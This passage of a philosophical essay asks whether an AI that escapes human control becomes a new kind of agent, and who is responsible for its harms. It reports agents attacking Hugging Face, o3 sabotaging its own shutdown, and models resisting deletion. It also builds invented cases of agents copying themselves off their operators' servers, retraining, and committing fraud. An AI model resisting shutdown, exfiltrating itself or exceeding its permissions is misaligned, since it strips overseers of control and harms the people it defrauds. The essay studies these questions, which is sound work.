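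Escape could still lead to deeper changes over time. If the copies retrained themselves, they would change their own rules even from the designer's point of view, and they might end up with goals that nobody gave them. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) distinguishes between models that copy their own files exactly and models that reproduce by training successors. Exact copying lets a model multiply but not evolve, because the copies do not vary. Training successors introduces errors that later generations can inherit. A supervised system could also retrain itself, so the difference would come from the retraining rather than the escape, but after an escape nobody could reverse the change.

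### Whether a system that pays its own bills maintains itself

Both disputed entries in the last column arise because the escaped agent now earns the money it needs to keep running. There is a good case that it maintains itself. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) defines lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence, and the trading agent does this every time it pays the rent on its computers. If it trades badly for long enough, its computers will shut down.

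One might object that an escaped AI does not keep itself going, because it relies on computers and electricity that it did not make. Hintze answers a similar objection to the idea that a language model could be alive by pointing out that no known organism makes everything it depends on. Humans need a mate to reproduce and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and a virus uses its host's entire metabolism. Someone who buys groceries with their wages is surely keeping themselves alive, and it is not obvious why an AI that buys computer time with trading profits is different.

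The best reply is that the groceries become part of the person. A body rebuilds itself out of what it eats, and falls apart if it stops eating. Paying rent does nothing to the trading agent's model file. The file would be the same after a year without payment, and anyone who had a copy could start it again. Figà-Talamanca discusses a self-driving car whose software sends it to refuel when the tank is low, and argues that the software preserves the car, not itself. Hintze's point does not answer this reply, because the objection is that the agent's activity does not produce the thing that acts, not that the agent depends on other things. The trading agent therefore meets the looser definition in *OpenLife* but fails Barandiaran and Almendros's condition, and earning more money would not change that.

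It is harder to say whether the escaped agent is precarious. Each copy could lose its computer, but with copies in a dozen countries, losing one hardly threatens the rest. The agent may have been more precarious when it ran only on the firm's machines and an engineer could end it with one command. It is also unclear whether its survival matters to the agent itself or only to its task. We have supposed only that it pays the rent because it cannot make profits on a computer that is switched off.

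Masumori and colleagues have tried to build agents that live on what they earn. They put six AI agents on the internet with a starting balance of $600, charged them for each call to a language model, and treated running out of money as death. None earned enough to keep going. From 9 May 2026 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had written and published, the first money any of them had earned on its own.

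Part of the trouble was that websites demand phone numbers and proof that the user is human, the kind of obstacle that held up Mythos 5 for most of its session. The agents were also much worse at finding ways to support themselves than at solving problems set by others. The aim of survival was not clearly their own, either. The researchers removed an instruction against pursuing self-preservation that came with the underlying software, and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started far more activity themselves, but the researchers made other changes too and cannot separate the effects.

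Masumori and colleagues do not claim that their agents produce themselves as organisms do. Nor had the agents escaped, since people monitored them and could halt any of them. So a system can earn the money it runs on while fully under human control, and a system that escapes might never earn anything and run on stolen computing power instead. An escaped agent would lose the allowance. When the six agents ran out of money, the researchers stepped in, but nobody would do that for the trading agent, which would have to find money or computers elsewhere.

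## Arguments for and against a new kind of agent

The runaway trading agent gets the same results on most tests of agency before and after its escape. This does not quite refute the claim that it would be a new kind of agent, because it might be new in some respect that the tests leave out, such as whether it is one agent or many.

### Acting without intelligence

The best-known case for novelty is about AI in general and does not depend on escape. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, made it in response to ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In outline:

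1. Until now, anything that could learn to act more successfully was intelligent, or people believed that it was.
2. AI systems learn to act more successfully without being intelligent.
3. AI systems are therefore a form of agency that nobody had met before.

The argument is about learning because many unintelligent things have effects. A wave moves sand, but it cannot learn to move sand better. Animals can learn, and people used to think that gods and ghosts could too. ChatGPT's developers improved it with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards better outputs, yet Floridi thinks it understood nothing. He concludes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence". Moritz College of Law's notice for a later Floridi lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, repeats the claim and denies that AI has any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

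Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. He cites a chatbot that gave a silly answer when asked to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out for themselves how a scorer might check their answers. Floridi could reply that these agents didn't understand anything either, so much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligent" means.

If "intelligent" means able to solve problems flexibly, as Chai and Railton use the word, the second premise is false of those agents. If it means understanding what one is doing, the second premise may be true, but the first is doubtful. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, mentions people who think plants learn from their surroundings and solve problems, and hardly anyone thinks that plants understand what they are doing. Striano also discusses new materialism, the view that agency arises from the way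 matter is organised. For someone who holds that view, it is not very surprising that a thing can act without being intelligent. Wong (2025) makes the more basic objection that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act.

Even if both premises are true, a system that learns successfully without understanding would be a new combination of familiar traits. Animals already learn successfully, and waves and thermostats already lack understanding, so the system would not differ in nature from everything before it. The combination would also be just as new in a chatbot under constant supervision as in an escaped AI.

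### Van Lier's reply

van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that ChatGPT acts by itself. A person has to write a suitable prompt, judge whether the answer makes sense and know what to correct. Van Lier therefore attributes the text to a "collaborative agent", an idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, which consists of the model and its user, with the user in charge. The user is intelligent, so this agent is not free of intelligence. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, makes a similar point about the companies, which constantly monitor and direct their chatbots at great expense.

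These replies were convincing for the chatbots of 2023. They are less convincing for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which spent days on a project that no person had prompted or was checking. They would fail entirely for a system that had escaped permanently, because no user or company would still be part of the collaboration.

Van Lier's reply suggests how escape could create an agent. If the firm and the model together were the agent, then after the escape the model acts alone for the first time. This is probably the best reason to think that escape itself makes the difference. But a part does not become an agent just by leaving a whole. Figà-Talamanca denies that an octopus's tentacle is an agent, and cutting it off would not make it one. The trading agent can carry on alone only because it could already choose its own trades while the firm was watching. Nyholm also counts every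 partner in a collaboration as an agent, including those under someone else's authority. On that view, the model was a dependent agent before the escape and is an independent one afterwards.

Van Lier also objects that Floridi uses the word "agent" too broadly. Floridi and Sanders first define an agent as anything that produces a change in its surroundings, and they accept that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. The objection is fair to that definition but not to their full account, which excludes earthquakes because they cannot change their own rules. Nor does it apply to Floridi's later argument, which excludes waves for the same reason.

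### Purposes without a user

Someone might argue that an escaped AI would be the first artefact with purposes of its own, because it would have purposes but no user, whereas every artefact so far has got its purposes from a maker or a user. A corkscrew, for example, is for opening bottles because people made it and use it for that.

List says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems may be the first artefacts in history to be genuine decision-makers, which comes close to calling them a new kind of agent. But his examples include self-driving cars and military drones, which have owners, so his claim is not specific to AI that has escaped human control. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are genuine agents, partly because they work within objectives that someone programmed. On their account, a system that no longer worked within those objectives would presumably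 have a stronger claim to agency.

The argument confuses two senses in which an agent's purpose can come from someone else. The first is that someone gave the agent its purpose. The trading agent tries to make money because the firm told it to, and that will still be true ten years after the firm has closed. The second is that someone can still change the purpose. Escape takes this power away from the firm. But if an army lays a landmine and then disbands, nobody can change the mine's purpose either, and we don't say that the mine has acquired purposes of its own.

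Unlike a mine, an AI system can reinterpret its task, and it can do so before it escapes human control. *How to Count AIs* traces an AI agent's goals to a mixture of its training data, two kinds of reward-based training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and the surroundings, and no human fully controls or observes that mixture. The resulting goals can differ from what anybody wanted, just as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may learn only that the living room is off limits and still use the bedroom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adopted the goal of helping one another while OpenAI could still have switched them off. If having goals that no user chose makes something a new kind of agent, that kind existed before anyone lost control of it.

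### Companies and states

Artefacts with goals that no person holds may predate AI systems. List argues that companies, courts and states are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and can act on the basis of both. If companies meet that definition, non-human agents have existed for centuries, and an escaped AI system would be another.

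List argues that companies literally have aims of their own, distinct from those of their managers, because economists cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as pursuing goals. On this view, we should provisionally accept whatever our best explanations require, as we do with gravity. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

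List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have also shown that a group can be committed to something that none of its members accepts. Suppose a board of three directors will launch a drug only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and votes on each condition separately. Each director doubts a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, and the company launches a drug that each director, acting alone, would have rejected.

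List even describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, while humans and other animals run on biological hardware and robots on electronic hardware. On this view, whether something is an agent depends on how it works, not what it is made of. This is a good argument against the idea that an escaped system would be the first agent that is not an animal.

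This answer is incomplete, because List concedes an important difference between companies and AI systems. A company is made up of people and can do nothing unless some of them act. People create an AI system, as parents create a child, but they are not parts of it, and it may then run with little or no human input. If everyone at the trading firm goes home, the firm stops, but its AI agent keeps trading. List also imagines systems that evolve in an artificial environment and have no human designer or operator. An agent that makes plans and interacts with people in markets, but has no people as parts, would have a new combination of traits.

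The international relations scholar Toni Erskine classifies moral agents by this difference. Erskine recognises two types today. Most adult humans are "flesh-and-blood" agents. States, companies and similar bodies are "institutional" agents, which Erskine compares to the sociologist Max Weber's "living machines" because they consist partly of people and partly of rules. A third type, "synthetic" agents, would have no living parts. Erskine thinks none exist yet, because a machine's reasons could be its own only if it could evaluate and revise the code that guides it.

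Who suffers from a punishment depends on the type of agent. Sanctions against a state hurt its citizens, whereas a synthetic agent has no members who would suffer if it were dismantled. Dismantling it might still hurt people who relied on it, such as an old person with a robot carer.

Erskine's synthetic agents would be a new type of agent, but not because they had escaped. Erskine distinguishes autonomy, which is an inner capacity, from freedom, which depends on circumstances. A soldier whose commander holds a gun to her head has lost her freedom to refuse an order, but she can still reflect on it. Escape gives a system this kind of freedom. Erskine's condition is that a machine can revise its own code, whether or not it has escaped.

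### One agent or many

We can usually say how many people are in a room and which of them broke the window. The argument from copying starts there:

1. With earlier agents, there is a fact about how many there are and which one did what.
2. With an escaped system that copies, merges and edits itself, there would be no such fact.
3. An escaped system would therefore differ in nature from earlier agents.

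The second premise has a lot going for it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review what philosophers have proposed as the individual behind a chatbot's words. Applied to the trading agent, the candidates are these:

- The model, in which case there is one agent however many copies are running.
- Each piece of hardware that runs the model. But one chip can handle many conversations at once, and successive steps of a single conversation can run in New York, Texas and California.
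- Each "virtual instance", meaning the model as it works through one conversation or task, on whatever hardware.
- Each "thread", the philosopher David Chalmers's choice, which can survive a switch from one model to another partway through.
- A persona, the character that the model adopts, either within one conversation or wherever the same model adopts it.

Beckmann and Butlin favour virtual instances and the two versions of the persona view. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that is supposed to last through a conversation. He thinks little more than the transcript connects one step of a chatbot's processing to the next, so the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores the results of processing earlier words and keeps using them. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction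 at the 101st word or word fragment draws on these results through 64,000 connections (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 earlier positions). They still accept that there may be no single correct way to count.

It can therefore be unclear whether anything has escaped. Suppose the trading agent copies its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds) to a computer abroad. *How to Count AIs* suggests that the agent may not have escaped, because it may consist of more than its weights. It may also want to achieve its goals itself, not just have someone achieve them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not achieve that goal when a friend reaches the top.

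People can change what an AI system treats as itself, so its self-concept does not settle whether it is a new kind of agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes five models that researchers gave different ideas of what they were. One version of each model identified with its weights, and another identified with a whole agent that included the weights as one component. In four of the five models, the second version objected less often to the deletion of the weights. It accepted replacement by an identical agent in 75% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. It accepted replacement by an unrelated agent in at most 9% of responses, except in one model, where it did so in 50%.

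Small changes in wording can have similar effects. *How to Count AIs* cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the instruction was to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that when two copies have identical memories, only the authorised successor continues the original agent. Under this rule, if the trading firm restored a backup and named it the successor, the runaway copies would no longer be the firm's agent, however much they remembered. The rule is sensible for deciding which copy may act in the agent's name, but it would be odd if the firm could change what the runaway copies are by naming a successor.

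The argument's first premise fails because uncertainty about how to count agents is not new. A flatworm cut in half can grow into two flatworms, and it is hard to say which is the original. When companies merge and split, lawyers have to decide which of the resulting companies is the old one. An agent that can plan, remember and use language would be new if someone could also copy it in the middle of a task with its memories intact. No person has ever been copied this way, though philosophers have long imagined it in stories about faulty teleporters.

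Copying therefore supports the middle reading of novelty, that an escaped AI would combine familiar traits in a new way. An AI can have this combination without escaping, since OpenAI was already running one model as thousands of agents. Escape would add a practical difficulty, because the owner would no longer have complete records of which copies ran and when.

### Differences of degree

Someone might object to all of these arguments that agency comes in degrees, that an escaped system would merely have more of some ingredient of agency than earlier systems, and that having more of it never makes a system a new kind of agent. The agency profiles of Chai and Railton and Dung support the first claim, because their dimensions are matters of degree.

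Autonomy seems to come in degrees. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, uses an example from international relations, where a nation's autonomy is how much it controls what happens within its borders. No nation has complete autonomy, because other nations affect its costs and its access to resources. The same would be true of the runaway trading agent. Nobody can stop it, but data centres set its rent and other traders affect the prices it gets.

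The last step of the argument needs more support, however. Water cools gradually but turns to ice at a particular point, and that change matters even if Adler would call it superficial. Chai and Railton themselves suggest that clusters of similar profiles might correspond to different types of agent. So a large enough gap between AI agents and everything else could matter even if every dimension is continuous.

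There does not seem to be such a gap between controlled and escaped systems. OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face but did not know that its agents were behind it. A firm might be able to shut down nine out of ten copies of a system, or all of them if it had a month. These cases fall between full control and none. The argument from degree is therefore much stronger against the claim that escape creates a new kind of agent than against the claim that AI does. For escape, it supports the weakest reading of novelty.

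### The same weights before and after

The most direct objection to the claim about escape is that nothing happens to the system itself:

1. When a system escapes, the same weights go on running, with the same abilities and the same goals.
2. Escape changes only what other people can do to the system, such as stop it or give it new instructions.
3. A change in what others can do to a thing is not a change in its nature.
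4. Escape therefore does not turn a system into a new kind of agent.

This seems right about the moment of escape. A woman whose husband dies in a distant city becomes a widow at once, before she hears the news and without any change in her. The argument is easier to challenge on what happens to the system later and on whether the third premise is always true.

The first premise stops being true if the system keeps learning. Van Lier holds that an agent's options depend on what sort of thing it is, its history and its surroundings. He says these make each agent an "individual kind", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. An escaped system would soon have a history and surroundings unlike those of any supervised one. But every person is also an individual kind in this sense. Identical twins who go to different schools develop different habits, yet nobody concludes that they have become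 different kinds of agent.

More radical learning makes a stronger case for a new kind of agent. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Runaway copies could, hypothetically, retrain themselves on only their own results for ten years, until few of the original weights remained and they pursued goals that nobody gave them. Their own activity would then produce the model that acts, so they would come much closer to meeting Barandiaran and Almendros's condition that an agent must be the product of its own activity. The copies would have changed in nature, because they would have acquired properties that the original agent lacked.

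If the AI's copies came to produce and maintain themselves and choose their own goals, they would not necessarily be unlike every earlier agent. Bacteria have produced and maintained themselves for billions of years, and people choose goals all the time, so in these respects the copies would have become more like living things. Combining these abilities with exact copying would be stranger than anything discussed so far, although each part would still be familiar.

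Escape would not be the direct cause either, since AlphaZero learned under its developer's control. Escape would only remove the people who might step in. Dingoes, for comparison, probably descend from domestic dogs that people took to Australia thousands of years ago, and zoologists still argue about whether they are a separate species. The first dog to wander off was still a dog, but its freedom allowed thousands of years of change that no owner was there to prevent.

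### Whether being uncontrolled can be part of what a thing is

The third premise looks safest for things like dogs and machines. Someone could object that being beyond control is a deep fact about a system, not just about its circumstances, but this confuses being uncontrolled with being uncontrollable. A tiger in a zoo is under control, but it is still a wild animal. Similarly, if a system can defeat any attempt to restrain it, that ability may well be part of its nature, but the system had it before escaping, and the escape would only reveal it. If the system is merely uncontrolled, because someone lost a password, only its situation has changed.

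Some kinds of thing are defined partly by not being controlled, so escaping control can turn something into a new kind of thing. When a colony becomes independent, for example, it keeps the same people, land and buildings, and many of the same officials, but it becomes a sovereign state, partly because no other state rules it.

Striano's account suggests that a computer can be a tool, an agent or part of a network, depending on how people use and describe it. It draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's distinction between things that are unaffected by how people classify them, such as quarks, and things that change with how people classify and treat them. Hacking linked the second group to consciousness, but Striano extends it to computers. On this account, an escaped system that nobody used any more would no longer be a tool.

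The experiments that changed models' self-conception give this some support, since the models then behaved differently. An escaped system that read news reports describing it as a rogue machine might change too, but that would be another case of learning after the escape. If a new use is enough to make something a new kind of thing, then things change kind very easily, since a broken laptop would do so when someone used it to prop a door open.

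Even if "agent" does work like "sovereign state", that adds little support for the claim that an escaped AI would be a new kind of agent. A colony that gains independence becomes one more sovereign state, not a new kind of state. Similarly, an AI system that escaped would become one more uncontrolled agent, and there have always been many of those, such as wolves in remote forests. An uncontrolled agent that people had built, and that could plan and trade, would again be a new combination of features. The relational argument is compatible with that reading, and with the reading that an escaped system differs only in degree. It rules out the strongest reading, that the system becomes different in nature at the moment it escapes.

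### Agency as something people ascribe

All the arguments so far assume that agency is a property of the agent. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject that assumption on sociological and anthropological grounds. They think agency is always something one party ascribes to another, and that it cannot be separated from accountability. Treating something as an agent partly means evaluating what it does and seeing it as entitled to do some things and obliged to do others. They cite a study in which some people who used a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. On their view, neither group is mistaken about a hidden property of the chatbot, and it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "more" or "less" agency than they used to.

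If they are right, the relational argument fails at its first step, because an agent has no nature as an agent apart from its relations to others. The argument from degree fails too. An escaped system would be a new kind of agent only if people came to treat it as one. To tell whether people do, Timaite and Castelle suggest asking whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure or think blame pointless because the model cannot learn from it. Another test is whether people would give it a present and expect one in return.

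The obvious objection is that some things pursue goals regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The staff at Hugging Face had to shut out their attacker without knowing what it was. List would say the best explanation of those events includes an agent with an aim. Timaite and Castelle could accept that this explanation is useful and still insist that "agent", in the sense that matters for accountability, means more than that.

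Their view is a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI's novelty to shift responsibility. They warn that companies have a motive to describe their products as agents, since this can move blame away from the people who made them. And if treating a system as an agent already includes holding it accountable, then arguing that an escaped system should bear some of the blame because it is a new kind of agent assumes part of the conclusion.

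## What developers and operators are responsible for after an escape

A furniture maker uses an AI agent to buy its materials. Another company trained the agent's model, which the furniture maker runs on its own servers. To save staff time, the firm has given the agent a payment account and an administrator's password. In March the firm plans to switch its servers off for a weekend in the middle of a large timber order. So that it can finish the order, the agent copies the model, its instructions and its notes to a rented computer. On Monday the original carries on as before, and nobody notices the copy, which keeps trading. In November, short of money, the copy sends a sawmill forged proof of payment, takes £80,000 worth of oak and resells it.

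In this invented case, the developer is the company that trained the model, and the operator is the furniture maker. This is a second-degree escape because we know whose agent escaped, but nobody can stop the copy. If the model had run only on the developer's machines, the copy would have had to send every request there, and the developer could have cut it off. Nobody at either company wanted the sawmill cheated. Some philosophers would conclude that nobody deserves blame for the fraud, even if they don't consider the copy a new kind of agent.

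### Matthias's argument from learning

The argument goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which contrasted learning machines with ordinary ones. We have a workable rule for ordinary machines: the operator is responsible while the machine does what its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If you burn your house down with a normal candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. The operator has control because they know from the manual what to expect. For a candle, the manual is just common knowledge.

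Matthias thinks this rule breaks down for machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine do not write its behaviour line by line. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers that they cannot read, so they can only test it from outside.
3. A machine that goes on learning in use owes more and more of its behaviour to its surroundings, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
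4. Operators often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack or is somewhere they are not.
5. For a growing class of harms, therefore, neither maker nor operator had enough control, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible.
6. We cannot avoid the problem by giving these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

The fourth premise fits an escaped system especially well. Matthias writes that a software agent may act beyond its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator learns of a fault only much later, as OpenAI did with the attack on Hugging Face. The third premise is only partly true of the furniture maker's agent. Its model's weights stay fixed, but its notes grow, and after eight months they may include a good deal about which tricks work on suppliers.

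One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when lifts lost their human operators about a century ago. Blame for accidents moved to the manufacturer, the owner of the building or the careless passenger. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, so Matthias's old rule covers them, and their history does not show how to assign blame when a lift rewrites its own instructions.

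Two other weaknesses are more serious. The sixth premise is false for the furniture maker, which could have employed a human buyer or had someone approve large payments. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is central to the question of what a developer did wrong.

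### Sparrow's argument from choice

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an AI system that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. It makes no mistake about who they are. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom we should try for the war crime, and rejects each candidate:

- The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the system might choose wrong targets. Nor are they responsible if the system has learned from experience to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
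- The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will go astray. But a stray shell has not chosen where to land. The more truly the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choice.
- The machine is not responsible either, because Sparrow doubts that anyone could punish it.

Unlike Matthias's argument, Sparrow's does not depend on unpredictability. Sparrow points out that a child assassin might kill someone more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. He is concerned instead that children and some future machines have enough autonomy to put their acts beyond their commander's control, but not enough to be responsible themselves. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

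The argument assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. That assumption is too strong even for human beings. If a nightclub hires a bouncer it knows to be violent and he beats up a customer, both he and the nightclub are to blame. An officer who arms child soldiers also seems responsible when they kill civilians, though Sparrow thinks nobody is.

His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his premises. If it is wrong to send such a machine into battle, an officer who knows this and sends it anyway has done wrong. It would be odd if that officer deserved no blame for the deaths that made the decision wrong.

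### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can leave people without three other things as well, and that machine learning is only one of the causes. They distinguish:

- A culpability gap, when everyone involved has a genuine excuse. A crash with a partly automated car may involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers and a licensing agency, none of which could have prevented it alone. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI did.
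- A moral accountability gap, when people cannot explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to give the patient the reasons for it.
- A public accountability gap, when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for example because a private contractor wrote the software and keeps it secret.
- An active responsibility gap, when the people who design or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

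Three of these gaps seem to occur in the purchasing case, and the public gap would too if the buyer were a city council. The furniture maker's staff cannot tell the sawmill why the copy turned to forgery. Escape makes this worse because any record of the copy's reasoning is on the copy's own computer, whereas OpenAI could at least read what its agents had written. And perhaps nobody at the furniture maker thought it was their job to keep the agent on the company's servers.

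An active responsibility gap can make a culpability gap look larger than it is. "I never thought about it" excuses someone only if they had no duty to think about it. If containing the agent was part of the IT manager's job, the manager can be blamed for not thinking about it.

### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In a fuller version of the argument, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a gap as a case where an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being is blameworthy. They think that in every supposed case, either the people involved took proper care, so the harm was an accident and no blame is missing, or someone failed to take care earlier and is indirectly to blame. This indirect blame relies on tracing responsibility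 back to the earlier failure, and it can fall on designers, manufacturers and regulators.

Suppose a toddler slips past a babysitter who did everything right and sets fire to a house on purpose. Nobody is at fault, even though the toddler meant to do it. If the copy cannot respond to moral reasons, its forging a payment may also be nobody's fault, and in that sense an accident. Many people would still feel that someone must be to blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories allow us to assign and the amount that strong intuitions demand. Gaps can exist on that definition, but the intuitions may need correcting.

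Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the harm when making the earlier choice, and Matthias sets a high standard for foresight. He rejects the reply that a lift's maker can at least predict its behaviour statistically, because statistics can't rule out a particular error. But we regularly blame people who could not have predicted the particular harm. A cook who serves chicken left out overnight doesn't know which diner will fall ill, or whether anyone will, but is still to blame if someone does.

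It is enough to foresee the type of harm, so the outcome depends on how we describe that type. "An agent forges a receipt for oak in November" is too narrow, because nobody could have foreseen it. "Something goes wrong" is too broad, because it is always foreseeable. A reasonable test is whether a careful person who had the description in mind would have known what to do differently. "An agent with a payment account and an administrator's password goes on trading where nobody can see it" passes, because that person would have known to set a spending limit and block large uploads. A developer might have called this scenario far-fetched in 2020, but no developer can after the incidents of 2026.

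Tracing still has limits, because it requires an earlier fault and sometimes there is only a series of small ones. For example, an engineer skips one test, a manager shortens a trial by a week, and an administrator reuses a password. Each lapse might deserve mild criticism, but together they cost a sawmill £80,000. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think we can blame the company itself in such cases, because they regard companies as moral agents. Anyone who rejects that view is left with a real shortfall of blame, but it comes from the number of people involved and would be the same if the firm had lost control of a lorry instead of an AI.

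### From blame to control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem and should focus on control gaps. They define a control gap as the difference between what an agent can bring about and the moral control over its actions that it ought to have, or at least imitate. For example, the copy could sign contracts and move money, but nothing in it reliably kept it honest. The people who make and run such agents have a "duty of moral control", which requires them to narrow these gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp suggest four ways to do this: turning the machine into a moral agent, keeping it under meaningful human control, engineering it for safety, and controlling it socially.

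Escape removes human control altogether. The only remaining safeguards are whatever the developer built into the model and whatever checks outsiders make, such as a sawmill waiting for payment before it loads a lorry. The operator therefore has to fulfil most of its duty before anything goes wrong.

Escape also makes it harder to find out who failed in that duty. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, one for difficulty in identifying who is to blame and one for misalignments of control. The first would fit the furniture maker if its logs from March are gone, because someone approved the password but we may never learn who.

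Discussing control helps engineers work out what to fix, but it is less help to the sawmill's owner, who may want someone to be angry with. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers the victims' side and treats responses like resentment as important for making sense of what happened to them.

### An old dispute, and whether it matters

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think these writers are mostly repeating a disagreement that began with P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper on resentment. One side holds that facts about a person, such as their control and knowledge, make them responsible, and that our resentment at best tracks those facts. The other side, following Strawson, holds that our practices of resenting and forgiving determine who is responsible. Of the seven authors Oimann and Tollon examined, all who believed in responsibility gaps took the first view.

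This explains why the two sides often misunderstand each other, but both still need to look at what the furniture maker did. Even followers of Strawson usually say that resentment has to be fitting, since otherwise a majority could make small children responsible by resenting them. Like their opponents, they will want to know about the password and the unread logs before they decide whether resentment of the furniture maker is fitting.

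Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from the philosophers Simpson and Müller. We accept that bridges sometimes collapse, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, arguing that society should reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person involved, and set the tolerance for failure as low as is technically feasible. On their view, some harms will then be nobody's fault, and no one will have been wronged.

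Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comparison assumes there is a standard of reasonable care for AI. Engineers have one for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about whether anyone can set one for AI. They add that when nobody is culpable, people have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. The comparison is also harder to apply to escapes because a collapsed bridge does its damage once, whereas an escaped copy may defraud another sawmill next week, so a number of escapes that seems tolerable could still lead to too much harm.

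### Taking responsibility without fault

If nobody is at fault, someone might still agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person who takes up a prestigious office should accept responsibility in advance for what an unpredictable machine does. The furniture maker could appoint a director on those terms.

Such an agreement can give the director duties to explain and to put things right, but it is less clear that it can make the director deserve blame. If I promise to take the blame for your burglary, you still committed it. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow differently, by distributing responsibility through the military chain of command. That works better for an army than for a furniture maker and a software company, since neither company commands the other.

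*Responsibility Before Freedom* argues that a machine cannot have its own right to act freely, because it cannot recognise the same right in others or be subject to blame for violating it. Instead, users lend the machine their own right to act. This account fits the agent's orders before March, but by November the copy is acting for nobody. The furniture maker could reply that it never lent its rights to a second agent, much as you have not lent your car to a stranger who copied the key.

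Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer the most promising version in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that nobody can usefully check every action of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. Instead, before the agent starts, the person in charge should set its rules, its values and the conditions for handing a decision back, and should then inspect the results afterwards. That person is answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Duff's neighbour is in a similar position, since he has to explain the damaged car whether or not he drove badly.

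Baum and colleagues also list where such oversight can fail: in specifying the rules, in translating them for the agent, in the agent's compliance, and in inspection. If the furniture maker never told its agent to stay on the firm's servers, the specification failed. If it did and the agent copied itself anyway, compliance failed, and the question becomes whether the developer that trained the agent is responsible. In either case inspection also failed, because nobody checked the logs. Their account still applies after an escape, more so than the others, because the opportunity to take precautions came before March and the copy's departure doesn't change that.

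### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a theorem to show that responsibility must sometimes go missing, however good the oversight. They imagine dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares and lay down four rules:

1. Nobody has a share unless their action made a difference to the outcome.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
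3. Somebody's share is larger than some fixed minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

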